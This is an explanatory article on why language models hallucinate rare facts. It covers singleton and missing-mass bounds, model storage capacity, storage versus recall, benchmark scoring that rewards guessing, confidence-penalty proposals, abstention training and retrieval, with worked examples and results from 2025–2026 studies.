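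Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, come closest to comparing much larger models' error rates with counts from a corpus. They asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers. The error rate, which counts both invented and omitted names, was above 98 percent for rarely cited papers and below 37 percent for highly cited ones. The models' developers haven't published their training data, so Zhong and colleagues searched two open corpora for the titles and first authors of a sample of the papers. On average, papers with at most four citations had almost no matches.

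This evidence doesn't establish that the missing mass explains the errors, though it might suggest it. Small differences in capitalization and punctuation greatly changed the counts, so a paper with no matches may still be in the corpus. Zhong and colleagues conclude from a separate multiple-choice test that the models often failed to retrieve information they had stored. The models had also been post-trained, and they had little room to decline because the prompt required them to return only names.

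Differences in wording make it difficult to count how often a fact appears in training data. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated English Wikipedia with the people, places and organizations that each passage mentions. The Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may appear as "Buffalo" or just "the team", while "Buffalo" elsewhere means the city. A search for the full name misses many mentions, but adding nicknames brings in false ones. When they searched for names and nicknames, ignoring capitalization, the share of correct results fell to 27 percent as the search returned more passages, compared with over 97 percent for the annotated corpus. Even their annotations identify things rather than facts, so a passage that mentions both a person and a city might not state that the person was born there.

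Missed mentions can badly distort a singleton rate. Suppose every fact in a corpus occurs exactly twice, and a search finds each mention half the time. It will find both mentions of a quarter of the facts, one mention of half of them, and neither mention of the rest. Half of the mentions it finds will look like singletons, so the measured singleton rate will be 50 percent when the true rate is zero.

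Researchers who only want to relate frequency to accuracy can avoid the least reliable counts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes names with a count of zero, because the software may have failed to recognize them. It also estimates the counts for one corpus from a random 10 percent of the documents. Sampling is reasonable for common names, but a fact that occurs ten times in the corpus will occur about once in the sample, so the sample's singleton rate can be much higher than that of the whole corpus.

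Frequencies in a database are a poor substitute for frequencies in the training corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often things appear in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, with how often they appear in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The correlation was only 0.29, so something rare in the database may be common in the corpus. Starting from a list of known facts also gives the wrong denominator for the singleton rate, because the denominator must count every statement of a given kind in the corpus, including statements about people and events that no database lists.

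Even after duplicates and paraphrased copies are removed, a corpus's singleton rate depends on what counts as one fact. An obituary might give a date of birth that appears elsewhere and a list of relatives that doesn't. If the whole obituary counts as one fact, it is a singleton, but if the date and the list count separately, only the list is. Any measurement would therefore have to specify the kind of fact and the rules for counting it.

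## Would a larger model or more data remove the errors?

A model may get a rare fact wrong because the fact was missing from its training data, because it didn't store the fact during training, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. The bounds for calibrated models cover only the missing facts. A larger model does no better on those, because extra parameters can't supply them. But it can make far fewer errors of the other two kinds, so its total error rate can still fall a lot.

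As a made-up example, suppose people ask 100 questions about birthdays, and the training corpus contains the answers to 80 of them. Four models of increasing size are trained on it. Each model always names a date, and we ignore lucky guesses.

| Model | Never seen | Seen but not stored | Stored but not recalled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Medium | 20 | 12 | 13 | 45 |
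| Large | 20 | 2 | 6 | 28 |
| Very large | 20 | 0 | 1 | 21 |

No model that learns from this corpus and always answers can make fewer than 20 errors. Someone who knew only the first three totals might instead expect a few more increases in size to bring the errors close to zero.

Real models do improve steadily with size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Newer models did not clearly beat older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 percentage points a month that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning skills, by contrast, have been fitting into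 ever smaller models.

Larger models are usually trained on more text as well, so Li's trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. It also can't show how many errors would remain in a very large model. Most of the harder questions came from public databases, so the test probably includes few facts that are missing from every large corpus.

### How much can a model store?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information models store by training them on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen details. From a model's errors on these details, they calculated how many bits it must have stored. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. Models that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

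A day of the year takes about 8.5 bits to specify. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 1.6 billion birthdays, if it didn't also have to store the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that such a model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Later measurements gave different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much each model would help to compress its training data. As they added data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, and Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found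 between 0.5 and 1 with random sequences. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence only once the model could predict at least 90 percent of it, while Morris and colleagues also counted partial memorization, which probably explains some of the difference. All four studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

This capacity is large compared with a list of birthdays but small compared with a corpus. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of that text. Text compresses well and much of it contains no arbitrary facts, but the model still can't store everything. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual examples until their capacity was full, then memorized less as they learned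 general patterns. For a model of fixed size, more data can therefore reduce the number of facts it has never seen while increasing the number it has seen but not stored.

Useless training text hinders the learning of rare facts most. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was useless. This reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, cut the factor of 20 to 2.

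Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied what a small model leaves out. In their simplified network, a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* features that have the highest utility. For example, suppose a common task makes up 90 percent of the data, and its three features reduce the error by 50, 10 and 2 units. Their utilities are 45, 9 and 1.8. A rare task makes up 1 percent of the data, and its one feature reduces the error by 100 units, for a utility of 1. A network with room for three features leaves out the rare task's feature however much data it sees, but a network with room for four includes it.

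Huang and colleagues also tested how networks forget a rare task by withholding it for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presenting all its missed examples in a single batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next one, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak, and what the networks learned about the rare task built up. The researchers saw the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

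However, these tasks recurred, whereas a model has only one chance to learn a singleton and must then retain it for the rest of training.

### Is one exposure enough?

The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends partly on how much it has already learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models on invented biographies and found three phases. A model first learned which answers were common overall, such as which universities came up often. Its performance then stalled before it started to learn facts about individuals. The length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

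During the stall, the model was developing its attention patterns, which control what earlier words it uses to predict the next one. To recall a birthplace, for example, it has to use the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the stall disappeared. Early exposures therefore do little to store a particular fact, but they help the model store later facts more quickly.

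Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained on random bits instead of language. The training data had 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each, and some appeared far more often than others. Larger models needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence, and models of every size memorized faster as training went on. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure.

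The model forgot the original sequences once the new ones had replaced them. Nguyen and colleagues recorded when the model first memorized each sequence but not how long it remembered it, so we can't tell from the experiment how many singletons a model would still remember at the end of training. Gottesman and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training.

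Small models that must also learn language seem to need many more exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

More exposures can sometimes make up for a smaller model. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to find the right web page for a search query. A model with 0.6 billion parameters put the right page first for 67.4 percent of its training queries after 16 exposures to each, whereas one with 14 billion parameters did so for 64.3 percent after two. After two exposures, the small model had stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, so it still had spare capacity.

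The extra repetition did not help the small model with new queries for the same pages. Its success rate on these queries fell from 17.9 percent after two exposures to 14.5 percent after 16, while the large model reached 22.1 percent after two. The small model had learned to match particular queries to pages without learning much more about the pages.

### Learning more from one document

If a model needs many exposures and the corpus contains only one, a developer can rewrite the document many times. Allen-Zhu and Li compared training on 40 versions of each biography, shown 25 times each, with training on a single version shown 1,000 times. The models stored about the same amount of knowledge per parameter, so the extra versions used little capacity. Rewriting also made the knowledge easier to use. In their earlier work, a model that had seen only one wording could recite the text but answered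 almost no questions about it.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a smaller effect in modern models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models that saw the same statement repeatedly often gave only roughly correct answers when they had to apply a fact or combine it with another. Lenient grading raised their scores by 26 to 28 percentage points. Models that saw varied restatements gave more precise answers.

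Rewriting can require a lot of text. *SPA* (2026) found that five rewritten versions of each passage gave an accuracy of 58.2 percent, and that 27 versions did better. For one collection of long documents, it used about 350 times as much rewritten text as original text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) had a model write its own study material, including paraphrases and links to other knowledge, and produced a trillion tokens of this material from Wikipedia.

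These methods help a model store singletons, which an accurate learner often must do, by Feldman's theorem. They don't add facts the corpus lacks, so the missing mass stays the same. However, counting every rewritten version as a new sample reduces the singleton rate to zero, just as duplicating the corpus does. Rewriting can also introduce errors, because the rewriting model sometimes invents details, as Allen-Zhu and Li observed.

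Storing facts better doesn't make a model more cautious about facts it hasn't seen. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, models became overconfident about people absent from the training data as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in it.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from recall, using 2,150 hard-to-guess facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the order the article gave the fact and two in reverse. For example, a model might have to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played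 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But when they answered immediately, they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. A fact counted as recalled only if the model did well on all four questions, so some of these failures involved facts it could recall in only one direction.

Gemini 3 Pro was almost as likely to have stored facts from rarely viewed articles as facts from popular ones, but it was much less likely to recall them immediately. It had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least viewed fifth of articles and 99.5 percent of those from the most viewed fifth. It could immediately recall 63.3 percent of the stored facts from the least viewed fifth and 84.6 percent of those from the most viewed fifth.

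When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, though Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still failed on 11 to 12 percent of all the facts. Reasoning helped more with rare facts, where Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues also found that, in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors, as they do between the small and medium models in the invented example above. The test can't distinguish facts that were missing from a model's training data from facts that were in the data but weren't stored. However, developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so the 1-billion-parameter model had probably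 been trained on most of the facts it failed to store.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps a model answer questions that need no calculation. One is that writing more text gives the model more computation before it has to answer. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6 percent without reasoning and 26.2 percent when they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. On another set, the same filler raised accuracy from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping or lowered accuracy.

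The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. The researchers took the facts mentioned in the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This restored most of the benefit of reasoning. But the model sometimes invented the related facts, and its final answer was then more likely to be wrong.

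Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct. By this measure, a model that is only guessing can appear to know a fact, since 100 different guesses at a birthday would include the right date 27 percent of the time. Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence that reasoning improves recall. They found that models that reasoned gave the correct answer more consistently, rather than trying a wider range of answers.

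Recall can probably be improved further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models learn to recognize facts and to recall them at different points in training, so a model that can't produce an answer may still pick it out of a list.

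None of this helps with an arbitrary fact the model never saw, because there is nothing to recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning did produce correct answers for 5 to 20 percent of the facts that a model seemed not to have stored, but those answers may have come from inference, lucky guesses, or facts that the storage test had missed. The high storage rates don't show that these models keep most of their singletons, because Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent, even in rarely viewed articles, and may appear on many other websites.

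### How quickly does more data shrink the missing mass?

Only new data can reduce the number of facts missing from a model's training data. If the source doesn't change, the missing mass falls towards zero as the corpus grows, at a rate that depends on the tail of the distribution.

Suppose the *i*-th most common fact has probability *C* × *i*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1 and *C* makes the probabilities add up to one. After *n* samples, facts with probabilities far above 1/*n* have almost certainly appeared, and facts with probabilities far below 1/*n* almost certainly have not. The missing mass is therefore roughly the total probability of all facts rarer than 1/*n*. The rank *m* at which the probability drops to 1/*n* satisfies

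*C* × *m*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, so *m* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*).

Adding up the probabilities of all the facts beyond that rank gives approximately

missing mass ≈ *C* × *m*^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1).

Since *m* grows in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*), the missing mass shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)). With *a* = 2, this is 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as much data cuts the missing mass to a tenth. When *a* is closer to 1, the tail is longer and more data helps less:

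| *a* | Missing mass left after a hundredfold increase in data | Increase in data needed to cut it to a tenth | Share of distinct facts seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 32 times | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 100 times | 50% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1,000 times | 67% |
| 1.25 | 40% | 100,000 times | 80% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 100 billion times | 91% |

In Feldman's Zipf examples, *a* is exactly 1, which is possible only if the list of facts is finite. The missing mass then falls much faster once the sample is large enough to include nearly every fact.

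The last column of the table doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Samuel Karlin proved the results behind it in 1967, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) restated and extended them. For these distributions, the number of distinct facts and the number of singletons both grow in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*), and the fraction of distinct facts that are singletons approaches 1/*a*. The singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by *n*, shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−(1−1/*a*)), as in the derivation above.

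With *a* = 2, Karlin's formulas give about 1,382 distinct facts in a million samples, of which 691 are singletons, and about 13,820 distinct facts in 100 million samples, of which 6,910 are singletons. The singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of samples, falls from 0.069 to 0.0069 percent. The fraction of distinct facts that are singletons stays at half, so it doesn't reflect this improvement.

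The constant fraction is still useful, because it shows how long the tail is. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* shows that the share of distinct facts seen once is a reliable estimate of 1/*a* in a large sample. If we call this share *s*, doubling the sample should reveal about

(2^*s* − 1)/*s* × (number of singletons)

new facts. In Efron and Thisted's counts for Shakespeare, 46 percent of the distinct words occur once. If his vocabulary follows such a distribution, *a* is about 2.2, and a second body of work of the same length would contain about 11,700 new words.

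As the missing mass shrinks, the lower bound on hallucination can also become useless before the errors disappear. With *a* = 2, the singleton rate is about 0.69/√*n*. At 99 percent confidence, Kalai and Vempala's 2024 bound subtracts about 6.2/√*n* for sampling variation alone, so the bound is below zero for a corpus of any size. But for these distributions, the ratio of the singleton rate to the missing mass approaches one as the sample grows. If nothing in the corpus distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, a calibrated model should therefore still state falsehoods at roughly the singleton rate. With *a* below 2, the singleton rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, so the bound can become useful when the corpus is large enough.

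Text that copies what is already in the corpus doesn't count as new samples, so a hundred times as much text may shrink the missing mass by much less than the table shows.

### New facts and new sources

Kalai and Vempala assume that the world never changes, but new facts keep appearing as people are born and publish papers. Suppose a model's training corpus ends in December, and that in text from the following year, 2 percent of statements give older facts that the corpus missed and 3 percent give facts that didn't exist in December. The missing mass is then 5 percent. With *a* = 2, a hundred times as much text from before December would cut the share of missed older facts to 0.2 percent but leave the share of new facts at 3 percent, for a total of 3.2 percent. The model could learn the new facts only by further training or by looking them up.

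Even regular retraining may not reduce the singleton rate for some kinds of facts. In Kalai and Vempala's example of posts about lunch, every meal is a separate fact. A corpus that grows by covering more days gains new meals as fast as it gains new posts, so the share of posts that describe a meal nobody else mentions can stay the same indefinitely.

Developers also add new kinds of text, which changes the source. Das and Srivastava point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers each have their own distribution of statements, as does any fixed mixture of them. A calibrated model has to match the mixture its corpus came from.

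Suppose a model has learned a million birthday statements from an encyclopedia whose missing mass is 1 percent. The developer adds a million more from local newspapers, whose missing mass is 60 percent, and nobody appears in both sources. The missing mass of the combined source is the average, 30.5 percent. A calibrated model that writes freely will state false birthdays about 30 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, even though it has learned more birthdays. It makes more errors because half of its statements are now about local people, and the corpus doesn't include most of the birthdays that local newspapers print.

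Someone who asks the model questions may see the opposite. If half of the questions are about encyclopedia entries and half are about people in local newspapers, the original model has no information on 50.5 percent of them, and the new model has none on 30.5 percent. If both models always answer, the new one will make fewer errors.

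## How far do abstention, post-training and looking things up get round the bounds?

The models in these examples always give an answer, but an assistant can also say that it doesn't know. Declining to give a stranger's birthday, for example, avoids a false answer but doesn't tell the user the right date.

In the earlier example of 100 birthday questions, the large model can recall 72 of the answers. The other 28 were either missing from its corpus, not stored, or not recalled. The table shows four ways of using the same knowledge, again ignoring lucky guesses.

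| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 72 | 28 | 0 | 28% |
| Declines exactly when it lacks the answer | 72 | 0 | 28 | 0% |
| Declines 20 of the 28 it lacks and 6 of the 72 it has | 66 | 8 | 26 | 11% |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | no answers |

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, is 72 percent in the first two rows, although one model states 28 falsehoods and the other none. In the third row, accuracy is 6 points lower because the model declines some questions it would have got right, but it makes 8 errors rather than 28. Declining questions cannot raise accuracy above 72 percent.

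The model in the second row is miscalibrated. Pretraining discourages miscalibration, so developers have to produce this model's behaviour afterwards. They can succeed only if they reward that behaviour and the model can tell which answers it doesn't know.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing partly because the field's main tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Guessing at 28 unknown birthdays adds less than a tenth of a point on average, but that still ranks a model that guesses above an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know".

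The proof works for any question and any beliefs about the answer. There are finitely many plausible responses, and the test accepts at least one that isn't an abstention. If we add up each non-abstaining response's probability of being accepted, the total is therefore at least 1, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that response has a positive expected score, whereas abstaining always scores zero.

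Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to find out how common such scoring is. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). The exception was WildBench, where another language model marks responses to real users' requests out of ten. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair response with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

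Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0 percent confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

On SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer 2.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined 63.2 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

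### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

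With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Under this rule, the four models in the table above score −12, 72, 42 and 0, and the model that always answers has the lowest score.

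India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to state the penalty in each question, and to do this in the tests developers already care about rather than in new hallucination tests they can ignore. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that rarely abstains does better when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains does better when it is large. Stating the penalty lets a single model adjust when it abstains and do best at every penalty, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for this by counting right and wrong answers at each penalty, without asking the model for a probability.

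In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four assistants. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the questions didn't mention the scoring. The error and abstention figures are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point.

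| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1% | 61 / 9 / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7% | 42 / 14 / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4% | 36 / 15 / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33% | 34 / 20 / 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the questions stated a penalty of one point per error, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 18 to 30 points per hundred questions. When the stated penalty was zero, the models used their two attempts to pick the better answer instead of declining, and their scores rose slightly.

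Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only when more than 75 percent confident.

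This result weakens the claim that scoring is the main obstacle. The proof shows that a model that maximizes a right-or-wrong score will never decline to answer, but it doesn't show how many of today's errors such scores cause. The four assistants answered too often even when told the penalty, so changing the instructions isn't enough without better training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so lower accuracy on one test doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

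Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also check whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, which it doesn't need to do when the test states the penalty. Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined also leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "sometime in autumn".

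### What current assistants do

Some evaluators now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

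At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The other figures in this table follow from those numbers.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
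| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score at 1 point per error | 54 | 46 |
| Net score at 3 points per error | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69 percent means that when it didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. About a quarter of all its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers, but only about 7 percent of its answers were wrong.

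Claude Fable 5.1 does better than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a correct answer, and worse if the penalty is larger. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but this wasn't enough to put it among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

Newer models have since taken the lead on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second by 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). High accuracy often comes with a tendency to guess. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it ranked first on accuracy in this test but 15th on avoiding hallucination.

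A developer can also move a model along this trade-off from one version to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Claude Mythos 5 when it could not look anything up. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two versions had learned the same facts, the extra answers were right a little less than half the time.

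Developers' own figures need some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement show GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate changing from 4.2 to 2 percent within a few hours. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. The changes raised Astra's apparent advantage over Sol from about three times fewer hallucinations to nearly five times fewer.

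The proposal to change the main tests, rather than add separate ones, has had some success. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy 10 percent of the weight in its general index of model ability, and avoidance of hallucination 5 percent. If the index simply adds these rates, it no longer rewards wild guesses on factual questions, because a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results gains from answering one more question only when its chance of being right is above about 58 percent.

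Under these weights, a model with Claude Fable 5.1's results would gain little or nothing by replacing a refusal with a correct answer. The correct answer would raise its accuracy, but also its hallucination rate, because the same number of errors would be divided by a smaller total of errors and refusals. A plain penalty for each error, as Kalai and colleagues propose, doesn't have this flaw.

### Training a model to decline

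Post-training can reward declining directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many questions, and the training procedure makes the responses that earned high rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for an error. A model with a chance *p* of being right expects a reward of *p* − λ(1 − *p*) for answering, so it should answer only when

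*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

This is the same calculation as in the proposed test, with λ as the penalty. When λ is zero, the threshold is also zero, so training teaches the model to guess whenever it has any chance of being right. A method called TruthRL sets λ to 1, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each of several penalties.

A fixed penalty λ gives a model a single confidence threshold for answering. A threshold of 50 percent may suit a quiz, but someone asking about a drug dose may want 95 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 19. The 2026 paper therefore trains a single model to follow different confidence targets. It reports that this largely preserved the model's general abilities and gave competitive calibration across several tests and model sizes. The model needs no separate program to decide when to answer.

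Prompts can encourage a model to abstain without any further training. The method in *I-CALM* (2026) uses prompts to request the model's confidence, state what it gains or loses by answering, and instruct it to be humble and truthful. According to the paper, much of the earlier research on abstention used questions that nobody could answer properly because they were vague or lacked support. A question about a rare fact does have a definite answer, so declining is right only if the model hasn't learned it.

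The difference between not knowing an answer and claiming that nobody can know it also affects how researchers count refusals. In experiments for *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a second language model sorted responses from two small models into answers, abstentions and claims that the question was unanswerable. If a newspaper printed a woman's birthday, a model could still truthfully say "I don't know her birthday", but "Nobody can know her birthday" would be false. A scoring scheme that treats both as abstentions would reward some falsehoods.

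Some post-training may work against abstention. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it can at first lower its hallucination rate and later raise it.

### Can a model tell which facts it lacks?

Rewarding a model for declining works well only if something in the model distinguishes the facts it has stored from those it hasn't. The results for GPT-5-mini suggest that something does. Without instructions to guess, it answered 36.8 percent of the SimpleQA questions and got 43 percent of those answers right. When instructed to guess, it answered another 61.7 percent of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its results on the questions it had already answered stayed the same, it got only about 9 percent of the additional ones right. That would mean it had mostly declined questions it would have got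 wrong, although more than half of its original answers were also wrong.

The consistency check gives similar evidence. In the table above, 66 to 81 percent of the answers it removed from the four assistants' responses were wrong. This is expected for arbitrary facts, because if a model has never seen a birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over the year, two independent guesses will agree only one time in 365, whereas its answers will nearly always agree if it has stored the date well. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have failed such a check.

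But a model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose that a person's name or profession leads it to give the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time. Its two answers will then agree at least 64 percent of the time, and the check will usually miss the error. Such repeated mistakes may explain some of the remaining errors, which ranged from 9 percent of questions for Gemini 3 Pro to 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The check also removed correct answers, which lowered Grok 4's accuracy by about 13 points. Some of these answers may be facts that the model had stored but recalled unreliably, and for those, more reasoning would work better than abstaining.

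### Looking facts up

The lower bounds assume that a model can learn about arbitrary facts only from its training data. That assumption no longer holds when the model can search, because a search gives it a new document when someone asks the question. The model then only has to find the date in the document, which it can do even for people who did not appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination.

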